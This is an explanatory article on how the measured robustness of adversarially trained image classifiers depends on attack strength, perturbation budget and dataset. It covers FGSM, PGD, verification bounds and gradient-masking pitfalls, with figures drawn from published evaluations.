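# How the robustness of adversarially trained image classifiers depends on attack strength and dataset difficulty

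## What robust accuracy measures

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to cause a mistake. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The usual way to make one robust is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network while it is learning and trains it to label the altered images correctly. Full adversarial training attacks each training image in many small steps, while fast adversarial training uses one step or a method that needs similarly little computation. Researchers compare the resulting classifiers by their robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly after an attack. That share depends on the classifier, but also on how good the attack is, how much it may change each image, and how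 hard the original images are to classify.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it a wrong class of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see.

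Random noise harms a classifier much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.065 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused the same network no errors. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits nearly unreadable, it classified about half of them correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". A classifier can therefore do very well on average over all small changes and still fail on nearly every image, because one bad change per image is enough.

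### The threat model and its budget

"Small" needs a number. A threat model is the rule that says which changes the attacker may make, and the perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the rule allows. Let x be the image, written as a list of n colour values between 0 and 1, and let δ be the list of changes to those values. Two ways of measuring δ dominate the field:

- ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"): the largest single change, max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), must be at most ε.
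- ℓ2: the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), must be at most ε.

In both cases, the altered image x + δ must still be a valid image. An adversarial example is any x + δ that follows the rule and that the classifier labels incorrectly.

The most common budget is 8/255 under ℓ∞. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8. A pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) can become anything between (112, 56, 192) and (128, 72, 208). A change of 8 is about 3% of the full range and is hard to notice. The attacker may change all 3,072 colour values of a 32×32 image at once, choosing the direction separately for each.

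An ℓ2 budget limits the overall length of the change across all colour values. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can move one value by half the full range, or move all 3,072 values by little more than 2 steps out of 255 each. Moving every value by the full 8 steps that the ℓ∞ budget allows gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over the limit of 0.5. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and a score under one is a poor guide to the score under the other.

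Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted the allowed set of changes to capture perceptual similarity. They took the ℓ∞ rule as a natural choice and left fuller notions of similarity to later work. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adopt budgets from the literature that are small enough to keep the true label the same, and assume an attacker who knows the network completely. They regard robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, since a classifier that small changes can fool is fragile, and one that withstands them may still fail when an image is rotated or its colour is changed.

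### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Write f(x) for the class the network assigns to x, y for the correct class, and N for the number of test images. Then:

- clean accuracy = (number of images with f(x) = y) / N
- true robust accuracy = (number of images with f(x + δ) = y for *every* allowed δ) / N
- robust accuracy under attack A = (number of images with f(x) = y and f(x + δ) = y for the δ that A *found*) / N

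Nearly every published robustness figure comes from an attack, which searches for a δ that makes the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) as large as possible and returns whatever it has found when its time runs out. Attacks are used because nobody can check every allowed δ. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

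### Two senses of "stronger attack"

An attack can be stronger because it searches better within the same budget, or because it has a larger budget. The literature uses "stronger" for both, although they have quite different implications for the classifier.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes a case with both. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks, on JEM-0, a classifier with 92.82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They estimated the earlier figures from the tables in the paper that introduced the classifier.

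| Budget (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy, original evaluation | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% |
| 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |

Across each row, the budget is fixed and the attack's search improves. The measured accuracy falls because the weaker attack overestimated it, not because the classifier became less robust. Down each column, the budget grows. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level, and here the measured figure drops by 36 points under AutoAttack. A robust accuracy figure means little unless both the attack and the budget are reported with it.

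### Ceilings from attacks, floors from proofs

A successful attack on an image proves that an adversarial example exists, but if the attack fails, there may be none or the search may have missed it. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. Robust accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

A proof can show that no allowed change to an image will alter the classifier's answer. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value x with the range it could take, from x − ε to x + ε. It uses these ranges to calculate the range of every unit in the network's first layer, then continues layer by layer up to the class scores. The image passes if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The share of test images that pass is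 the verified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The ranges are generally too wide, though. Suppose that two units both carry the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic forgets that the two move together and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Errors like this pile up with depth. So an image that fails the proof may be perfectly safe, and verified accuracy is a lower bound:

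verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy rarely come close, but they nearly meet for one MNIST network from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, introduced a way of training networks so that their robustness can be proved. At ε = 0.3 under ℓ∞, the network had a robust accuracy of 93.96% against AutoAttack, and Croce and Hein cite a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points.

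Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network misclassified 162 without any perturbation, and AutoAttack caused it to misclassify another 442. The proof covers 9,332, leaving 64 whose robustness is unknown. The published evaluation used a weaker attack and put robust accuracy at 96.38%, about three points above the proven 93.32%. AutoAttack closed most of that gap by lowering the estimate to 93.96%.

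### Why tight brackets are rare

The gap between accuracy under attack and provable accuracy widens with the perturbation budget, even for a network built to be verified. Zhang and colleagues tested one MNIST network at three budgets, using both a 200-step attack and a proof. The two figures differed by 0.32 percentage points at ε = 0.2, 0.97 at ε = 0.3 and 3.01 at ε = 0.4.

The floor also depends heavily on the method of proof. In another of their experiments, interval bounds verified 89.32% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 for a small network trained with those bounds. Two other methods, which are typically much tighter, verified 34.74% and 2.23%. The network's true robustness was the same in all three cases, but it had learned weights that suited interval bounds.

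Ordinary adversarial training is not designed to make a network's robustness easy to prove. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares adversarially trained networks with networks of the same seven-layer design that were trained for such proofs. It uses AutoAttack to find an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a modern verifier, which splits each problem into cases until it can settle them, to find a lower bound. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and verified accuracy, in that order, in per cent.

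| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Adversarially trained | Trained for proofs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 / about 0 | 98.85 / 94.64 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 / about 0 | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 41.99 / about 0 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 / about 0 | 40.06 / 31.14 / 28.19 |

The "about 0" is based on only ten images. The verifier could not settle any of them within 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues tested no more. This leaves a bracket of roughly 0 to 41.99% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, which is too wide to be useful, and the low end does not mean that the networks are fragile. The network trained for proofs has a bracket less than one point wide, but its clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower and its accuracy under attack is about 5 points lower.

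These networks are also small. The number of cases a verifier of this kind must check can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and interval ranges widen with every layer, so deeper networks and larger images are harder to verify. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) reported the first ImageNet network with a meaningful proof. Its verified accuracy was about 6% on photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, at a budget of 1/255, where guessing would get 0.1%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still compares methods on shrunken ImageNet photographs at 1/255.

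For the large adversarially trained networks that most of the literature covers, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, but proofs give no useful lower bound. Croce and colleagues leave proofs out of RobustBench because the proven bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, especially when the network was not trained to improve them. This is a sensible choice for a leaderboard, but it means a better attack could lower any of the scores.

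### The datasets and their customary budgets

Five datasets carry most of the comparisons.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Resolution | Customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 28×28, grey | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 32×32, colour | ℓ∞ 8/255; ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 32×32, colour | ℓ∞ 8/255; ℓ2 0.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64×64, colour | ℓ∞ 8/255 (1/255 in work on proofs) |
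| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | varies, often cropped to 224×224, colour | ℓ∞ 4/255; ℓ2 3 |

Comparing scores across rows in the last column can be misleading. In the tests by Croce and Hein, an ImageNet classifier kept 27.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an attack budget of 4/255, and a CIFAR-100 classifier kept 18.95% with a budget of 8/255. The higher score doesn't show that ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, is the easier dataset, because the attack budgets, networks and training methods all differed.

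The MNIST budget of 0.3 is more than nine times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and enough to turn a black background visibly grey, yet good classifiers still score above 90%. Giving every dataset the same budget would not fix the comparison. Melis and colleagues could prove 98.53% of MNIST images safe at ε = 0.1, about three times the CIFAR-10 budget, so at 8/255 good MNIST classifiers would all have almost the same score.

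## Gradient attacks from one step to many

An attack has to find a harmful change among a vast number of allowed ones, and most attacks search by following the gradient of the network's loss. The gradient gives, for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute the gradient by running the network forwards once and backwards once. Attacks differ in how many times they compute it, how far they move each time, where they start and which loss they use. Any of these choices can change the measured robust accuracy by several percentage points.

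### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Write L(x) for the loss on image x, and g₁, …, gₙ for the entries of the gradient there. For a small enough change δ, the loss stays close to a straight-line approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε without regard to the others, and so can maximise the sum one term at a time. The best choice is δᵢ = ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

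x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The attacker then clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or εmn, where m is the average size of the gradient entries and n is the number of colour values. The rise therefore grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. Random noise changes the loss far less because most of its terms cancel. If all the entries have the same size, random changes of ±ε typically move the loss by about εm√n, which for a 32×32 colour image is about 55 times less than FGSM does.

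FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget when the model is logistic regression, a linear model that adds up weighted pixel values to choose between two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are not linear, but the same attack at the same budget made one misclassify 89.4% of MNIST images. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence that networks behave almost linearly near ordinary images.

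But the approximation can fail well inside the budget. Suppose an image has a single pixel, and changing it by δ raises the loss by δ(1.2ε − δ). The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = ε, which raises the loss by 0.2ε². The loss peaks earlier, at δ = 0.6ε, where the increase is 0.36ε². FGSM overshoots the peak because it computes the slope only at δ = 0.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

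Smaller steps fix much of this. An attacker who starts at δ = 0, takes steps of ε/4 and remeasures the slope before each one moves to 0.25ε, then 0.5ε, then 0.75ε. The slope at 0.75ε is negative, so the next step goes back to 0.5ε, and the attack then alternates between those two points. Its best gain is 0.35ε², at δ = 0.5ε, which is 97% of the maximum.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same for every colour value at once. Its update rule is

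xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)))

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, ∇L(xᵗ) is the gradient at that image, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls the image back inside the budget. A full attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each colour value, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each value up or down by α, according to the sign of its gradient entry.
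4. Project: return any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and clip to the valid range again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until k steps are complete.
6. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

Suppose a colour value was originally 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the attack has raised the value to 127 and the gradient is still positive, the next step gives 129 and the projection returns it to 128. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds ε. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, which usually minimises a function. The attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

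*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes PGD as nearly identical to an earlier iterative version of FGSM, apart from PGD's random start. It also states that FGSM was never meant as a strong test of robustness and should not be the only attack in an evaluation.

### The first attack tables

Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard test. They attacked two adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and one for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and reported their accuracy under attack. They varied the number of restarts only on MNIST.

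| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD-40, one run | 93.2% | – |
| PGD-100, one run | 91.8% | – |
| PGD-40, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD-100, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

FGSM overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's robustness by at least 10 points. On MNIST, increasing the attack from 40 to 100 steps lowered the score by 1.4 points, and running the 40-step attack 20 times instead of once lowered it by 2.8. However, the 20 runs require 800 gradients per image, compared with 100 for the single 100-step run.

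These figures have held up quite well. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the released versions of the two networks, whose clean accuracy differs slightly from the figures above, and found robust accuracies of 88.50% and 44.04%.

### Steps and step size

The number of steps matters only in relation to their size. With budget ε and step size α, an attack needs 2ε/α steps to move a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 on MNIST, so crossing the range takes 60 steps, and a 40-step run that starts too far from the best point may never reach it. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2/255, so crossing takes eight steps and PGD-7 falls just short. This may partly explain why longer runs found more adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb, that the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional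 to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size.

PGD can do worse than FGSM if its steps are too small. In the one-pixel example, ten steps of ε/100 reach only δ = 0.1ε and gain 0.11ε², about half of what FGSM gains in one step. This has happened in practice. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which studied classifiers for tabular cybersecurity data rather than images, investigated why PGD was weaker than FGSM in an earlier paper by the same group. With ten steps, the conventional step size of 0.01 was the weakest of the five settings compared, and PGD overtook FGSM only once the step size reached 0.05. Carlini and colleagues consider it a sign of a faulty attack when many steps do worse than one.

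Steps can also be too large. In the one-pixel example, a step of 2ε moves the pixel from one end of its range to the other and back, and the attack never beats FGSM's 0.2ε². *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, shows the same effect with a ten-step PGD attack prepared on some detectors and then applied to others. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, steps of 0.01 reduced the detectors' ability to separate real from generated images by 64.8%, steps of 0.03 by 57.6%, and steps of 0.05 by 40.1%. When the budget doubled to 16/255, steps of 0.03 worked best.

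No single step size suits every classifier. Croce and Hein attacked each network in their collection with 100 steps and five restarts, and varied only the step size. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε reduced robust accuracy to 44.93%, 44.83% and 46.46%, so the two smaller steps worked about equally well and the largest was the weakest. On another CIFAR-10 network, the same steps reduced it to 17.04%, 13.79% and 4.39%, so the largest was by far the strongest. Croce and Hein suspect that ordinary gradient steps work badly on the loss surfaces of networks like the second, and that huge steps do better because they act as a partly informed random search.

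### Random starts and restarts

Unlike the one-pixel loss, which has a single peak, a real network's loss has many peaks within the budget. A run of PGD generally climbs a peak near its starting point, so restarting from different points gives the attacker more chances to find a higher one.

Random restarts help more when the peaks in the loss around an image differ more in height. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, continuing each run until its loss stopped rising. The runs ended at widely separated points, but for any one image their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does, and they called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks.

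Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the idea with stronger attacks. They first used common default settings, then searched for better step sizes and counts, and finally added many restarts. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images for networks they trained only on PGD examples. The default attack took 40 small steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. The tuned attack took larger steps, with 200 on MNIST and 400 on the other datasets.

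| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Default, one run | Tuned, one run | Tuned, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% (10,000 restarts) |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% (100 restarts) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 16/255 | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% (100 restarts) |

The Tiny-ImageNet scores are higher than the CIFAR-10 scores partly because the Tiny-ImageNet attacker had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than reaching any wrong class. On MNIST, restarts alone lowered the score by 4.7 points. This is consistent with the finding of similar peaks, because a slightly higher loss is enough to make a borderline image misclassified, and 10,000 tries may find it.

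Restarts matter far more when a defence has distorted the loss surface. Mosbach and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with logit squeezing, which penalises large class scores and takes little compute. The same three attacks reduced its accuracy to 70.6%, 39.0% and 5.0%. For a network trained with a related method, they plotted the final loss of 10,000 attack runs on single images. On some images, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example.

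Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starts has proved effective. However, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starts use no information about the network under attack, and that giving every image the same number of steps wastes effort on images that are very hard to attack.

An evaluator who only wants to rank networks may need fewer restarts. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of features, by a measure derived from PGD-10. The rankings with one restart and with five had a correlation above 0.97. However, that measure is not robust accuracy, and a ranking can be stable even when all the scores are too high.

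### Which loss to maximise

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use in training. A classifier first computes a score, or logit, for each class. Call the logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and let z_y be the logit of the correct class. The network converts them into probabilities, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

cross-entropy = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + …)

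The attacker's real aim is to have some wrong class score higher than the correct one. A margin loss measures exactly that:

margin loss = (highest logit among the wrong classes) − z_y

The margin loss is positive when the classifier is wrong and negative when it is right. It can disagree with cross-entropy about which image is the better attack. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one has a logit of 2.0. In image A, all nine wrong classes have logits of 1.9. The classifier is right, but the correct class has a probability of 11%, so the cross-entropy is 2.21. In image B, one wrong class has a logit of 2.1 and the others are far below. The classifier is wrong, but the correct class has a probability of 47%, so the cross-entropy is 0.74. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore prefers A, even though it is not an adversarial example. The margin loss is −0.1 for A and 0.1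 for B, so an attacker who maximises it prefers B.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) popularized the margin loss in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attack looks for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong class, rather than for the highest loss within a fixed budget, and they compared seven losses for it. On MNIST, with projected gradient descent and randomly chosen target classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss both succeeded every time, but the changes had an average ℓ2 length of 4.11 with cross-entropy and 3.41 with the margin loss. They attribute the difference to the gradient of cross-entropy, which grew from about one millionth near the original image to about one half near the closest adversarial example. As a result, no fixed balance between keeping the change small and raising the loss could suit both places.

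PGD with signs largely avoids that problem because it ignores the size of each gradient entry, but it fails when the entries are exactly zero. If a network is so confident that the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, the computed gradient of cross-entropy becomes zero and the attack stops changing the image. This is one form of gradient masking.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the choice of loss makes little difference, and cross-entropy sometimes gives the stronger attack. Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy with the margin loss using 100 steps of size ε/4, five restarts and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 44.81% accuracy under cross-entropy and 45.77% under the margin loss. But across all 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, accuracy averaged 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under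 the margin loss, and a minority of networks account for most of that gap. In the most extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network kept 85.72% under cross-entropy and 0.53% under the margin loss. An evaluator can't know in advance which kind of network is under test, so it is safer to try both losses.

### Why the number of steps is a poor measure of strength

The step count that papers often use to describe an attack can be a misleading measure of its strength. PGD-100, for example, is not necessarily much stronger than PGD-20. In the one-pixel example with steps of ε/4, the attack reaches its best gain of 0.35ε² on the second step and then moves back and forth across the peak, so 1,000 steps gain no more than two steps do.

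Croce and Hein found the same pattern in real networks. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps on 1,000 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using two adversarially trained networks for each dataset and seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. With all but the smallest step sizes, the loss levelled off after a few steps, below the highest value they could reach. The smallest step sizes avoided this early plateau but gave no better results in the end. Auto-PGD, a variant that shrinks its steps as progress slows, reached a higher loss on all four networks.

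This weakens a popular check recommended by Carlini and colleagues, which is to plot an attack's success rate against the number of steps until the curve flattens, then double the steps to see whether the rate rises. The check can show that an attack needs more steps, but an attack that passes may still be stuck. For example, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the attack on a CIFAR-10 network to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered its robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found 52.9%. That evaluation used a subset of 1,000 images, which may have been slightly harder than average, since AutoAttack later gave the same network 54.92% on the full test set, but even this figure is more than two points below the plateau.

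### Following an attack step by step

Some researchers have hoped to learn more from the whole path of an attack than from its final score. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. He trained a small network with two convolutional layers three times, once on unaltered images and twice on a mixture of unaltered images and PGD-20 examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He measured robust accuracy using PGD-20 with three restarts.

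| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

He then recorded every step of a single PGD-20 run on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks looked similar and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that a loss curve shows how an attack progresses but is a poor guide to robustness. He reports that the step at which each image was first misclassified separated the networks much better. The network trained on unaltered images mostly failed at the first step, the one trained at ε = 0.1 failed at various steps, and the one trained at ε = 0.2 classified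 many images correctly through all 20 steps.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because he recorded the curves at ε = 0.1. At that budget, the two adversarially trained networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, 73% and 75%, so one would expect similar loss curves. The 60-point gap appears only at ε = 0.2. The failure steps also cannot distinguish the two networks much at ε = 0.1, because about 85% of correctly classified images survive the attack on one and 89% on the other, based on the accuracies in the table.

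Durgule's abstract also says the networks have similar gradient alignment, which is the similarity in direction between the gradients at successive steps. But his measurements differ sharply at the first step, averaging 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was more robust at the larger budget despite its less consistent gradients, which supports his narrower point that steady gradients are not a sign of robustness. All these results come from one small network design on one easy dataset, and he warns against generalising from them.

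## Defences that hide their gradients

A classifier can withstand gradient attacks without being robust. If its gradients are zero, random or misleading, they don't guide PGD towards adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy stays high even though such examples exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. Some designers have masked gradients on purpose, and others have done so by accident and mistaken the result for robustness.

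### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask its gradients, and how to get around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. The slope within that band is zero, so the attacker can't use the gradient to tell which way to change the value. But raising a value from 0.69 to 0.71 adds a seventh 1, and enough of these flips can change the classifier's answer. Athalye and colleagues get around the problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, then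 computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the step that blocks it. If that step only cleans up the image and returns nearly the same one, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

Random gradients come from defences that alter the image or the network by chance at every use. One ImageNet defence resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it to 331 at a random position. A change that works for one draw may fail for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over m random draws t₁, …, t_m, a method called expectation over transformation:

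g = (∇L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇L(t_m(x))) / m

An attack over many random draws reduced the accuracy of the classifier protected by the resizing defence from 32.8% to 0%. The defence's designers had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible.

Vanishing gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a very long computation. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, less than a million-billionth of it is left, and if each stage doubles it, the gradient explodes. PixelDefend, which uses a generative network to rebuild the image value by value before classifying it, has this problem. Its designers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% using BPDA.

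### Logits that are too large

Gradients can also vanish in an ordinary network, simply because its logits are large. Take three classes, of which the first is correct, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their probabilities. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇L = (p₁ − 1)∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + p₃∇z₃

Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the classifier gives the same answer for every possible image and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the weights in the formula change completely.

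| Logits | Probabilities | Weights on ∇z₁, ∇z₂, ∇z₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 0.705, 0.260, 0.035 | −0.295, 0.260, 0.035 |
| 400, 300, 100 | 1 − 4×10⁻⁴⁴, 4×10⁻⁴⁴, 5×10⁻¹³¹ | 0, 0, 0 after rounding |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the first probability rounds to exactly 1, which makes the first weight zero. The other two weights are below about 10⁻³⁸, where the format starts to lose precision and many systems round to zero. The gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD never moves from its starting point. The margin loss doesn't have this problem here because its gradient becomes 100(∇z₂ − ∇z₁), which has the same signs as before.

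Croce and Hein found an example in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), which had 81.30% clean accuracy. At ε = 0.031, an attack on the cross-entropy loss left its accuracy at 79.67%, which made the network look almost perfectly robust. A random search that used no gradients reduced accuracy to 47.99%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD's estimate of robustness far more accurate. Atzmon and colleagues' own evaluation gave 43.17%, about 3 points above AutoAttack's result. The gap was larger on MNIST, where they reported 97.35% and AutoAttack found 90.85%.

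*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for paper ballots, shows that the problem persists. It reports zero gradients in two kinds of trained network that were often completely confident in one of two classes. It traces the zeros to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, and a modified loss made the attack work again.

### Warning signs

Masking often shows up as a result that should be impossible if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five such results.

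A one-step attack may do better than a many-step one. Since an attacker who can take many steps can do anything a one-step attacker can, this suggests that the longer attack has got stuck.

One sign that a defence hides its gradients is that a black-box attack, which uses no gradients from the network under attack, does better than a gradient attack. An attacker with full access could run the black-box attack too, so full access should never make an attacker less successful. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' gradient attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. AutoAttack, by Croce and colleagues, checks for this sign and prints a warning if its black-box attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond its gradient attacks.

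Accuracy may also stay above zero when the budget is unlimited. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so a working attack must always succeed. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier has to give that grey image a single answer, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Yet one defence, which combines several networks through an error-correcting code, had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this budget. Its designers took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against masking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded that the results pointed to masking, and found a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms in the implementation.

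One of the remaining two signs is that trying 100,000 random changes finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none, which means the gradients are not helping the attack. The other is that an attack becomes less successful with a larger budget, which should never happen. The ballot study found the latter in a third kind of network, whose measured robustness did not fall steadily as the budget grew.

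A more direct check is to replace the gradient with random noise and see whether the attack gets weaker. *Keep It Real* (2025), which tested defences that compress an image to remove adversarial changes, did this to one of them. The defence looked about as robust as before, so its real gradient had barely helped the attacker.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence isn't masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some networks with masked gradients show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

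### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, to find out how common masking was. These were all the accepted defences whose designers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access, except two that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model that each defence's designers had chosen.

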